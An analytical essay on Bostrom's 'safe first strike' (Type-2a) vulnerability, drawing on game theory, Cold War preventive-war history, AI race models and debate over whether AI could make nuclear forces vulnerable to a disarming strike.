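# Bostrom's "safe first strike": technology that rewards using force first

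## What Bostrom means by a safe first strike

A safe first strike is an attack that destroys an opponent's ability to retaliate, so that the attacker escapes serious harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the phrase for an imagined version of the Cold War. Two superpowers hold enough nuclear weapons to devastate the world, and technology has developed so that only the one that attacks first would survive. Even if neither government wants a war, waiting becomes the dangerous choice for either one once it suspects that the other might attack.

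Bostrom offers the scenario as one example of a class of dangers in which a technology gives powerful actors both the means and a reason to cause a catastrophe.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, the claim is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point reach capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom leaves open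 whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes. Second, global governance is limited. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Third, the world's many actors have diverse, recognizably human motives. Many want money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

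Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that this defines a civilization mostly by what it lacks. The missing feature that matters for a safe first strike is global governance, because a government with perfect control over its own citizens can still attack its neighbor. Bostrom suspects that strong domestic control has made some past wars worse.

Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he is asking when a danger becomes bad enough to justify drastic remedies, and a nuclear holocaust would be bad enough. The threshold is still high, since the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half the required share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world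 GDP by an estimated 15% or less.

Bostrom sorts possible vulnerabilities into four types, and the safe first strike is the model for Type-2a. In a Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), mass destruction is so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual cause it by themselves. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"), a technology with a hidden risk devastates civilization by accident. The Type-0 label refers to an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter.

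### The altered Cold War

Many nuclear strategists believe that second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack, kept the real Cold War fairly stable. Both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability by the mid-1960s. Bostrom notes that before then, American war plans leaned much further towards a preemptive strike on the Soviet arsenal in a crisis. A state attacks preemptively when it thinks the other side is about to attack, and preventively when it wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In both cases, a nuclear attacker would try to make a disarming strike, also called a counterforce strike, aimed at the opponent's weapons rather than its cities.

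Bostrom changes three technical facts so that a disarming strike would work.

Missile submarines have mattered so much because strategists thought it practically impossible for an attacker to find and sink the whole fleet in a first strike. If submarines become easy to track, an attacker can target them like anything else. This change may be smaller than it looks. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were, in port or at sea.

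Nuclear weapons also become more fragile, so a nuclear blast destroys other warheads at a substantially greater distance. Doubling that distance quadruples the area that one attacking warhead covers. Hardened silos then protect less, and one warhead may destroy several missiles that their owner had spaced apart. Road-mobile launchers also become more vulnerable, because the attacker needs to know only roughly where they are.

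Finally, missile launches become very hard to detect. A country whose missiles cannot survive an attack may still plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads land, a policy known as launch on warning. If the country does not detect the launch, it learns of the attack only when the warheads explode, and by then its missiles have been destroyed.

For a time the United States kept some of its bombers in the air around the clock, and none of the three changes obviously affects a bomber already in flight. Bostrom mentions this option and its drawbacks, high cost and a greater risk of accidental or unauthorized attack, but does not explain why it would fail in the altered world. He claims only that a second-strike capability "might have been impossible" to ensure. If it was, the result would be severe crisis instability, in which each side has a reason to strike first during a crisis. Mutual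 fear could then set off a rush to all-out war, through a mechanism that the economist Thomas Schelling had analyzed in 1960.

In this scenario, a "safe" first strike is only relatively safe, and only for the attacker. Bostrom concedes that fallout would reach the attacker's allies and, to some degree, its homeland, and that a worldwide depression would follow. Smoke from burning cities might also cool the climate, causing a nuclear winter. War planners at the time largely ignored that possibility, so they could have believed a strike was safe when it was not, and that belief would be enough to give them an incentive to strike first.

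Such a strike could devastate civilization by Bostrom's definition even if nobody fired back. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff calculated that an American first strike, aimed mainly at the Soviet Union and China, would kill roughly 600 million people, according to *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner. That total excluded deaths from Soviet retaliation but included at least 100 million from fallout in mostly neutral countries such as Finland, Austria and India. World population was then about three billion, so the strike would have killed about 20% of people, above Bostrom's threshold of 15%.

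But the evidence for the figure is thin. The historian William Burr (2023) notes that no one has found the document behind it, and reports another official estimate of 212 million deaths for a full-force attack, or about 7%. Ellsberg, however, thought even 600 million was far too low because the planners had left out fire. In a passage from *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), reproduced in Milan's *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates*, he puts a realistic total at a billion or more. A one-sided nuclear war could therefore plausibly have passed the threshold, but on the lowest of these estimates it would have done so only with additional deaths from firestorms, famine or economic collapse.

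In the scenario so far, a state would strike first mainly to escape the fear of being struck. Bostrom adds a variant in which a large nuclear assault could also bring great economic gains, because new manufacturing or energy technology might make physical resources more valuable, or population growth might make farmland vital again. Some scholars of international relations think the long decline in the profits of conquest has helped keep the peace, and this variant would reverse that decline. It is worse in one respect, because proof that a rival has no plans to attack might restrain a state that is acting out of fear but would not deter one that wants the rival's land.

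### What the definition requires

Bostrom defines a Type-2a vulnerability as a level of technology at which powerful actors can do civilization-devastating harm and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, "face incentives to use that ability". This is weaker than the vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns devastation that is extremely likely. Devastation is also "extremely likely" in the definition of Type-1, the "default outcome" in Type-0, and the combined effect of everyone's actions in Type-2b. Only Type-2a requires no more than the ability to cause devastation and an incentive to use it, and people never do many of the things they have an incentive to do, because they have stronger reasons not to.

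Taken literally, the definition covers the actual Cold War. Both superpowers could devastate civilization, and in a bad enough crisis each had some reason to strike first. Yet Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a gray ball, and scholars dispute how close they came to being a black one. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who held that the probability of war was always very low. If Waltz and Mueller are right, a technology can meet the Type-2a definition even when devastation is very unlikely.

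The rest of Bostrom's paper supports a stricter reading. There he describes the danger as a technology that "strongly incentivizes" mass destruction, and he worries about a nuclear strike backed by incentives "that appeal to normally-motivated actors". On this reading, the reasons to attack must outweigh the reasons to hold back by enough to move most governments in that position. This closes most of the gap between the definition and the hypothesis. It also raises the standard of proof, since it is no longer enough to show that a technology gives some advantage to the side that strikes first.

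A Type-2a vulnerability requires actors with normal motives because there are so few actors. Suppose that one actor in a million would start a nuclear war for unusual reasons. If all eight billion people on Earth had the bomb, there would be 8,000 attackers, which is the Type-1 problem. Among the nine states that have nuclear weapons, the chance that even one would attack for such reasons is about 1 in 100,000. Rare malice therefore cannot create a Type-2a vulnerability. The incentive has to work on governments that want what governments usually want, such as survival and security. Only a few governments need to face that incentive, because a single attack can be enough to cause catastrophe. If each of two superpowers independently has a 50% chance of acting on the incentive, the chance that at least one does is 75%.

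The number may be higher than "a handful". Bostrom cites Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

The definition is also broader than the name "safe first strike" suggests, since it does not require a rival. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a special case in which several regimes together reach the threshold of devastation by killing their own citizens. Today a ruler who tried this would face revolt and economic collapse. An AI police force and a robot workforce could prevent both, although Bostrom expects they would often weaken the ruler's motive too.

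### When the harm is only a risk

Bostrom extends Type-2a further, to cover actors who merely gamble with civilization. His example builds on a real worry from 1942, when Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. But such calculations can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

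In Bostrom's "Castle Bravissimo" scenario, a nuclear bomb really can set the atmosphere on fire. If the bomb builders had calculated a 1% chance of this, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study, they would presumably have wanted to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler might not stop for a 1% risk, so they might well have gone ahead with the test. Nobody wants to destroy anything, but the rivalry gives the builders a reason to accept the risk, so Bostrom classes the case as Type-2a. It would be Type-0 if the builders and their rivals would have gone ahead even with full coordination, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

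The extension makes the loose wording more of a problem, because one gamble at 1% does not make devastation extremely likely. The chance of disaster reaches 50% after about 69 such gambles and 90% after about 230. A technology of this kind is a black ball only if the rivalry keeps producing new gambles, or if each one is far more dangerous than Castle Bravissimo.

Bostrom suggests in another footnote that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could be a real-world example. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks.

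For this Bostrom cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ with safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2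 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60%.

In this version of the model, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity at its maximum, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Knowing capabilities also raises the risk. If neither of two teams knows any capabilities, including its own, the risk falls to 50%.

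In that model each team makes a single choice, so none can slow down in response to a rival's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and adjust their speed continuously, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint can both be equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar range of outcomes for states. A race is the only stable outcome in its "Preemption" world, while in "Safe Harmony" it is rational for both sides to pause.

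In Bostrom's superintelligence example, the incentive therefore depends on how dangerous the developers believe the technology is. A developer who expects its own AI to ruin it has a selfish reason to stop. A superpower in the altered Cold War has much less selfish reason to hold back, because most of the destruction falls on the other side.

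## How a first-strike advantage becomes a motive to attack

A government that could attack safely still needs a reason to do it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, asks whether fear alone could be that reason. He imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, which gives each a reason to shoot first. Schelling's question is whether two rational players could reason their way into a fight as each round of suspicion adds to the one before.

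### Schelling's game

Two sides each choose to attack or to wait. If both wait, there is peace, which is worth 1 to each side. If one attacks while the other waits, the attacker gets *h* and the victim gets −*h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. As long as *h* is below 1, both sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack.

Schelling then gives them something to fear. Each side has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, perhaps because its leader is irrational, because someone launches by accident, or because it secretly prefers war. Both sides know both probabilities. Suppose that one side expects its rival to choose to wait. If it attacks, it gets *h* with probability 1 − *P* and 0 otherwise, so attacking is worth *h*(1 − *P*). If it waits, it gets 1 with probability 1 − *P* and −*h* with probability *P*, so waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *hP*. Waiting is better when

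(1 − *P*) − *hP* > *h*(1 − *P*),

which simplifies to *P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* = 0.5, peace therefore holds as long as *P* is below 0.5. If *P* is 0.2 on each side, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking only 0.4, so both wait. If *P* is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so both attack and end up with 0. The same happens if only one side has a *P* of 0.8, because the other attacks in self-defense and the dangerous side, foreseeing that, attacks too.

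### Does fear feed on itself?

In this game, mutual suspicion does not multiply the danger, although Schelling expected that it would. When *P* is 0.2 for each side, there is a 36% chance that at least one side attacks, which is exactly what accidents and irrationality would produce by themselves. Each side has already allowed for the other's 20% chance of attacking and still prefers to wait, so neither has reason to fear that the other will attack out of fear. When *P* is just under 0.5, the chance of an attack is about 75%, and still none of it comes from suspicion, but when *P* is above 0.5, war is certain.

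The result is also all-or-nothing when the two sides take turns. A small chance of an irrational attack at each turn adds up over a long game. If the total chance is high enough, whoever moves first attacks at once. Otherwise, neither side ever chooses to attack.

This depends on Schelling's initial assumption that if peace is the best outcome for both sides, both will trust each other to choose it. Without that trust, mutual attack is possible even when *P* is zero, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (0) than by waiting (−0.5). Schelling thinks the assumption is modest, but concedes that it becomes questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, which is the situation a safe first strike creates.

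Later in the chapter, Schelling shows how fear can build up gradually, for example through nervousness. If the householder's finger tightens whenever the burglar looks more frightened, and the burglar reacts in the same way, each makes the other more likely to fire. Neither is making a decision, but a government that decides by vote can behave similarly even if every voter is rational, because some members will vote to attack at a lower level of danger than others.

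The most realistic version involves warning systems. A more sensitive system is less likely to miss a real attack, but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off "retaliation" against a rival that has done nothing. When the danger of attack rises, a side will usually want a more sensitive system. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival adjusts too. Schelling shows that the danger may level off or keep growing. For example, if each side's chance of attacking is 2% plus half of its rival's chance, both settle at 4%. If the fraction is nine-tenths, they settle at 20%, and if each side adds its rival's full chance, both keep rising until war is certain.

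So the first result holds for leaders who make one clear decision with known probabilities, but not for forces that react to uncertain warnings. In Bostrom's altered Cold War, if nobody can detect a missile launch, radar cannot produce a false alarm, although governments could still react to rumors and intelligence reports. But a surprise attack then has its full advantage, because the target has no system to warn it.

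### What Bostrom's changes do to the payoffs

Schelling's payoffs are too mild for nuclear war, but he gives a formula in a footnote that works for any payoffs. Attacking by mistake costs a side the difference between peace and striking alone. Waiting by mistake costs it the difference between a war in which both strike and one in which only the rival does. A side prefers to wait as long as

*P*/(1 − *P*) < (cost of attacking by mistake)/(cost of waiting by mistake).

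The left-hand side is the odds that the rival attacks. The first row of the table uses Schelling's own payoffs, and the other rows are illustrative.

| Case | Peace | Only this side strikes | Both strike | Only the rival strikes | Attacking is better once *P* passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's game, *h* = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Secure retaliation | 1 | −90 | −95 | −100 | 95% |
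| Secure retaliation, but striking alone becomes safe | 1 | 0.9 | −95 | −100 | 2% |
| Safe first strike | 1 | 0.9 | −50 | −100 | 0.2% |
| Safe first strike with serious fallout and depression | 1 | −5 | −50 | −100 | 11% |

With secure retaliation, a side loses 91 if it attacks a rival that would have stayed peaceful, but only 5 if it waits and the rival attacks. The ratio is 18.2, so peace survives unless a side is about 95% sure that its rival will attack. With a safe first strike, those losses are 0.1 and 50. The ratio falls to 0.002, and a side has reason to attack if it thinks there is more than about a 0.2% chance that its rival will.

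Trackable submarines and fragile warheads mainly raise the payoff from striking alone, because fewer of the victim's weapons survive to hit back. They may also reduce the harm when both sides strike, if each attack destroys weapons the other side has not yet fired. Undetectable launches also raise the payoff from striking alone, because the victim cannot launch on warning. A side that waits therefore suffers the full −100 if attacked, instead of something close to the "both strike" outcome.

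The payoff from striking alone matters most. Changing only this payoff, from −90 to 0.9, lowers the threshold from 95% to 2%. The threshold is also very sensitive to how much the strike harms the attacker. If the fallout and depression that Bostrom concedes lower the attacker's payoff to −5, the attacker needs a suspicion of 11%, more than fifty times as much as before. That much suspicion is plausible in a severe crisis, but not in ordinary times.

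If striking first is better than peace, the loss from attacking by mistake is negative, so the condition fails even when *P* is zero. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and end up worse off than if neither had. This happens in Bostrom's variant in which the attacker gains from conquest.

Real leaders may not calculate like this. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) wrote fictional scenarios that end in a first strike and compared them with research on human reasoning. Most of the leaders in the scenarios attack out of desperation and fatalism, convinced that war is inevitable or that the enemy is almost certain to strike. This suggests that a leader's *P* could jump close to 1 in a crisis, which would endanger even a well-protected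 peace, though invented scenarios cannot show how common such thinking would be. Davis also notes that people tend to ignore very small probabilities, so in calmer times a leader might treat a 0.2% risk as zero and not launch a first strike even if it were safe.

### When it pays to be less dangerous

A side can sometimes gain by giving up its ability to surprise its rival. In one of Schelling's examples, *h* is 0.5 and the rival has a 60% chance of attacking irrationally. Attacking is worth 0.2 to the first side and waiting only 0.1, so it attacks. The rival foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0.

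Now suppose the first side visibly loses the ability to attack by surprise, so that attacking alone is worth 0 instead of 0.5. Waiting is still worth 0.1, so it waits. The rival sees that it no longer needs to defend itself, and both sides choose peace. The 60% danger remains, but the first side now expects to gain something instead of nothing. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

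With these payoffs, the method helps only when the rival's chance of an irrational attack is between 50% and about 67%. Below that range the first side would have waited anyway, and above it the first side attacks purely in self-defense. The rival must also be able to see the change, because a secret sacrifice would not reassure it.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

Mutual fear arises only when both sides would suffer by waiting. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university course notes, measures instability by multiplying the two sides' penalties for striking second. During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union could do no nuclear damage to the United States, so the American penalty was zero. The product was therefore also zero, and the notes rate the period as stable. But the measure leaves out the effect of expected changes in the balance.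 Everyone could foresee that the monopoly would end, and a state with a temporary advantage has a motive for preventive attack even if it has no immediate fear.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states fight. War destroys things, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they might fail is a commitment problem, in which a settlement exists but at least one side cannot trust the other to keep it.

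Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 70% today to 10% later. Fighting now is worth 70 − 20 = 50 to the declining state and 30 − 20 = 10 to its rival, so both would prefer a lasting division that gives the declining state between 50 and 90. But once the rival is stronger, it can expect 90 − 20 = 70 from fighting, so it will have no need to leave the declining state more than 30. The rival may sincerely promise more today, but nothing will force it to keep the promise. The declining state therefore attacks now, because it expects 50 from war and at most 30 if it waits.

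A shift in power does not always have this effect. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 40%, its rival would expect 40 from a later war and could leave it as much as 60, so a peaceful bargain would be possible. In this example, no later division can satisfy the declining state once the expected loss from its decline (here 60% of 100) exceeds the combined cost of war (here 40). A safe first strike makes that more likely by lowering the cost of attacking today and raising the chance of winning. The rival could make up the difference with an advance payment, but only if it has enough to give and would not become too weak by giving it.

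Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism drives both preventive war and preemptive attacks that arise from first-strike advantages. Suppose that, in the example, power is not shifting but whichever side attacks first has a 75% chance of winning. Each side then expects 55 from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both 55. Each would have to promise not to use its advantage, but neither could rely on the other's promise.

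A first-strike advantage can also make it harder for states to share information that might prevent a war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Russia might have offered Japan more if it had known how strong Japan was. But Russia had no reason to believe an unsupported claim of strength, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

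### The war that the United States did not start

The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and kept a large lead into the 1960s. If a passing advantage creates a strong motive for war, American leaders should have felt it, and many did. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) quotes a 1946 memorandum by General Leslie Groves, who had directed the atomic bomb project. Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build nuclear weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, saw the confrontation with the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma and favored immediate attack.

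The idea also reached presidents through official channels. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1947 report on the Bikini Atoll nuclear tests. The report concluded that offensive measures would generally be the only effective defense and that the United States must be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent it to President Truman with those paragraphs bracketed for his attention. In 1954, according to Field, a study group under the Joint Chiefs recommended considering "deliberately precipitating war" with the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower refused, and that autumn he approved a policy paper rejecting preventive war.

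One explanation for this restraint is that a strike would not have worked. Gentile recounts that a 1949 report for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight. The report concluded that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union, as the historian David Holloway notes. American planners also believed that Soviet forces could overrun much of Western Europe, so U.S. allies were exposed even though the United States itself was nearly safe from nuclear retaliation.

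By 1961 American weapons were far more powerful, but so were the weapons the Soviet Union might fire back. During the Berlin crisis that year, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only four operational intercontinental missiles, and the White House aide Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a disarming strike. According to Field, Kaysen estimated that five to thirteen million Americans might die, and warned that a few surviving weapons could wipe out New York and Chicago. On those figures, the United States would have fared much better than the Soviet Union but much worse than if it had not attacked and peace had held.

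Field instead argues that von Neumann's logic is correct for players who are rational and care only about themselves, so the absence of war shows that leaders were not such players. Gentile likewise stresses an American ideal of never throwing the first punch. Some evidence supports this. In 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its Air War College after he publicly recommended preventive war. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace", although Gentile warns that Truman was projecting later ideas about deterrence onto the 1940s.

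Field's argument works only if attacking was better for the United States than peace. Otherwise there was no prisoner's dilemma, and a selfish government could also have chosen to wait. Given Kaysen's casualty estimate, it is easy to see why a selfish government would have held back in 1961. Morality is more necessary as an explanation for restraint in the late 1940s, when the American homeland was safer, but even then there were serious military doubts about attacking. Early postwar studies also predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years, so American leaders faced a low *P* in Schelling's terms.

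This history counts against the looser reading of Bostrom's definition, on which any incentive to attack is enough. Generals and famous scientists found the incentive convincing, but Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not act on it. The history is weaker evidence about a truly safe first strike, because none of the three presidents had that option. Three presidents are also a very small sample. Even if each had had a 30% chance of ordering an attack, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that none of them did.

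The presidents rejected preventive war, but Field notes that the war plan Kennedy inherited from Eisenhower provided for a massive preemptive strike if a Soviet conventional attack on Europe seemed to be coming. Preemption is the motive in the altered Cold War, and the course notes call the years from 1953 to 1961 a "delicate balance", in which each side stood to lose a great deal by striking second. There was no nuclear war in those years either, but American presidents never faced a crisis that convinced them a Soviet attack had begun.

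## Whether AI could create a first-strike advantage

Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which different facts about submarines, warheads and missile launches make a first strike safe. AI could make a real first strike safer by helping one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces. It could also create a motive to attack even if those forces remain secure. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other states, may prefer to use force before that happens.

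### The case for vulnerability

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that nuclear forces are already becoming less secure. He writes that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI, drones and delivery systems threaten to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. He cites Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2017, without relying on superintelligence, that accurate missiles were defeating hardened silos and that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide.

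*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "superweapons" that much more capable AI might invent. Some would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Others would overturn the nuclear balance and give one state a "strategic monopoly". For example, AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, pinpoint every mobile missile launcher, or make possible a missile defense that stops all retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect superintelligence to speed up military innovation generally, so the decisive weapon could be one nobody has thought of yet. But they present these inventions as possibilities and do not show that any would work.

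### Why near-success is not safety

An attacker must find nearly all of its rival's weapons, including submarines at sea and launchers on the road. It must hit them almost simultaneously, because the rival can fire whatever survives the first strike. It will also want to cut the rival's leaders off from their forces and intercept any missiles those forces still launch.

Suppose the victim has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. Missile defense that stops nine out of ten surviving warheads would reduce the chance that at least one gets through from 87% to 18%.

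In reality, warheads' chances of survival are linked. Suppose the same 200 are on ten submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine. The average number of surviving warheads is still two, but now there is a 90% chance that none survive and a 10% chance that at least 20 do. The attacker therefore has good odds of complete success and a small risk of disaster. A shared fault in the attacker's sensors or software would have a similar effect.

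With the payoffs used earlier for a safe first strike, a state has reason to attack once it thinks there is a 0.2% chance that its rival will. If the strike carries a 10% risk of full retaliation, the threshold rises to about 16%.

### Finding the submarines

Forecasts about submarines have become more reassuring. An Australian National University study, described in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), concluded that missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages over the following three decades. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found only one real improvement: AI can help process the signals from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise without emitting sound. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely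 in the coming decades.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better algorithms have not made submarines easy to find. Submarines have become so quiet that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking, and submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has detected the other. A more sensitive system also produces more false alarms. If an attacker divided 10 million square kilometers of ocean into squares ten kilometers wide and searched them all, even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 100 false contacts per search, alongside perhaps ten real submarines. The defender can also use decoys and jamming.

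American missile submarines have access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they stay closer to home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. The United States is therefore best placed to attempt a disarming strike at sea, but its attack submarine fleet shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the defender more than the attacker, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily in its own waters than in a distant ocean. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

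In 2025, according to the South China Morning Post, Chinese researchers described an AI system that could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. Asia Times reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, point out that this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target submarines. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raises the possibility that the claim is psychological warfare. Even if the figure is right, the system would fall well short of what a disarming strike needs. If ten submarines each had an independent 5% chance of escape, there would be a 40% chance that at least one got away.

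The reassuring forecasts cover decades of technological progress at roughly the usual pace, but AI might compress that progress into a few years. Stefanick's point about home waters would still hold if both sides had the new technology, but would be much weaker if only one side did.

### Launchers, command systems and interceptors

On land, the attacker's main difficulty is that its information quickly goes out of date. A launcher that moves at 50 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within 25 kilometers half an hour after a satellite sees it. That area is about 2,000 square kilometers, though roads and terrain reduce it. The attacker therefore needs nearly continuous tracking. Breaking Defense (2025) describes U.S. plans for satellites that follow moving targets on the ground, with a constellation for tracking aircraft expected in the early 2030s.

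Missile defense is easier after a first strike than before one, because it has to stop only the missiles that survived. A shield that could never stop a full attack can therefore still look threatening to a rival. But even a limited shield is expensive. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that a space-based system would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The interceptors would also need regular replacement as they fell out of orbit. Stein and colleagues judge that Russia and China could easily field highly effective countermeasures.

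Fearon, whose work on commitment problems helps explain preventive war, doubts that even superintelligence could solve all of these problems together. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and that nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. An AI might improve the plan but could not reliably estimate its chance of success, so a cautious leader would have to risk losing cities on an untested prediction.

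The victim would also respond, and Fearon lists many options. It could keep bombers hidden or in the air, build decoys, or move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and distribute secret codes on paper. Commanders could choose between plans by flipping a coin, which no AI could predict. Against missile defenses, a state could use maneuvering hypersonic missiles or avoid missiles altogether. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, appears to be partly a response to American missile defense. If a cyberattack disabled the victim's command system, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

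Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. This argument is not conclusive, because a problem that is intractable in general can still have good approximate solutions in particular cases. But the survival calculation shows how good the approximation would have to be, and the defender can keep making the problem harder.

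Fearon's case is strongest for a large, technically advanced state that has time to adapt. It is weaker for a state with a small arsenal, and weaker still if the attacker's capabilities improve faster than the victim can build new forces. Some countermeasures are also dangerous. A missile that needs no contact after launch is harder to hijack, but nobody can call it back. A state could preserve its ability to retaliate while increasing the chance of an accidental or mistaken attack. Fearon accepts that better first-strike prospects could increase mutual fear in an intense crisis, though he thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely.

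### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

A state can bomb a rival's data centers even if it cannot disarm that rival. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might use force over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

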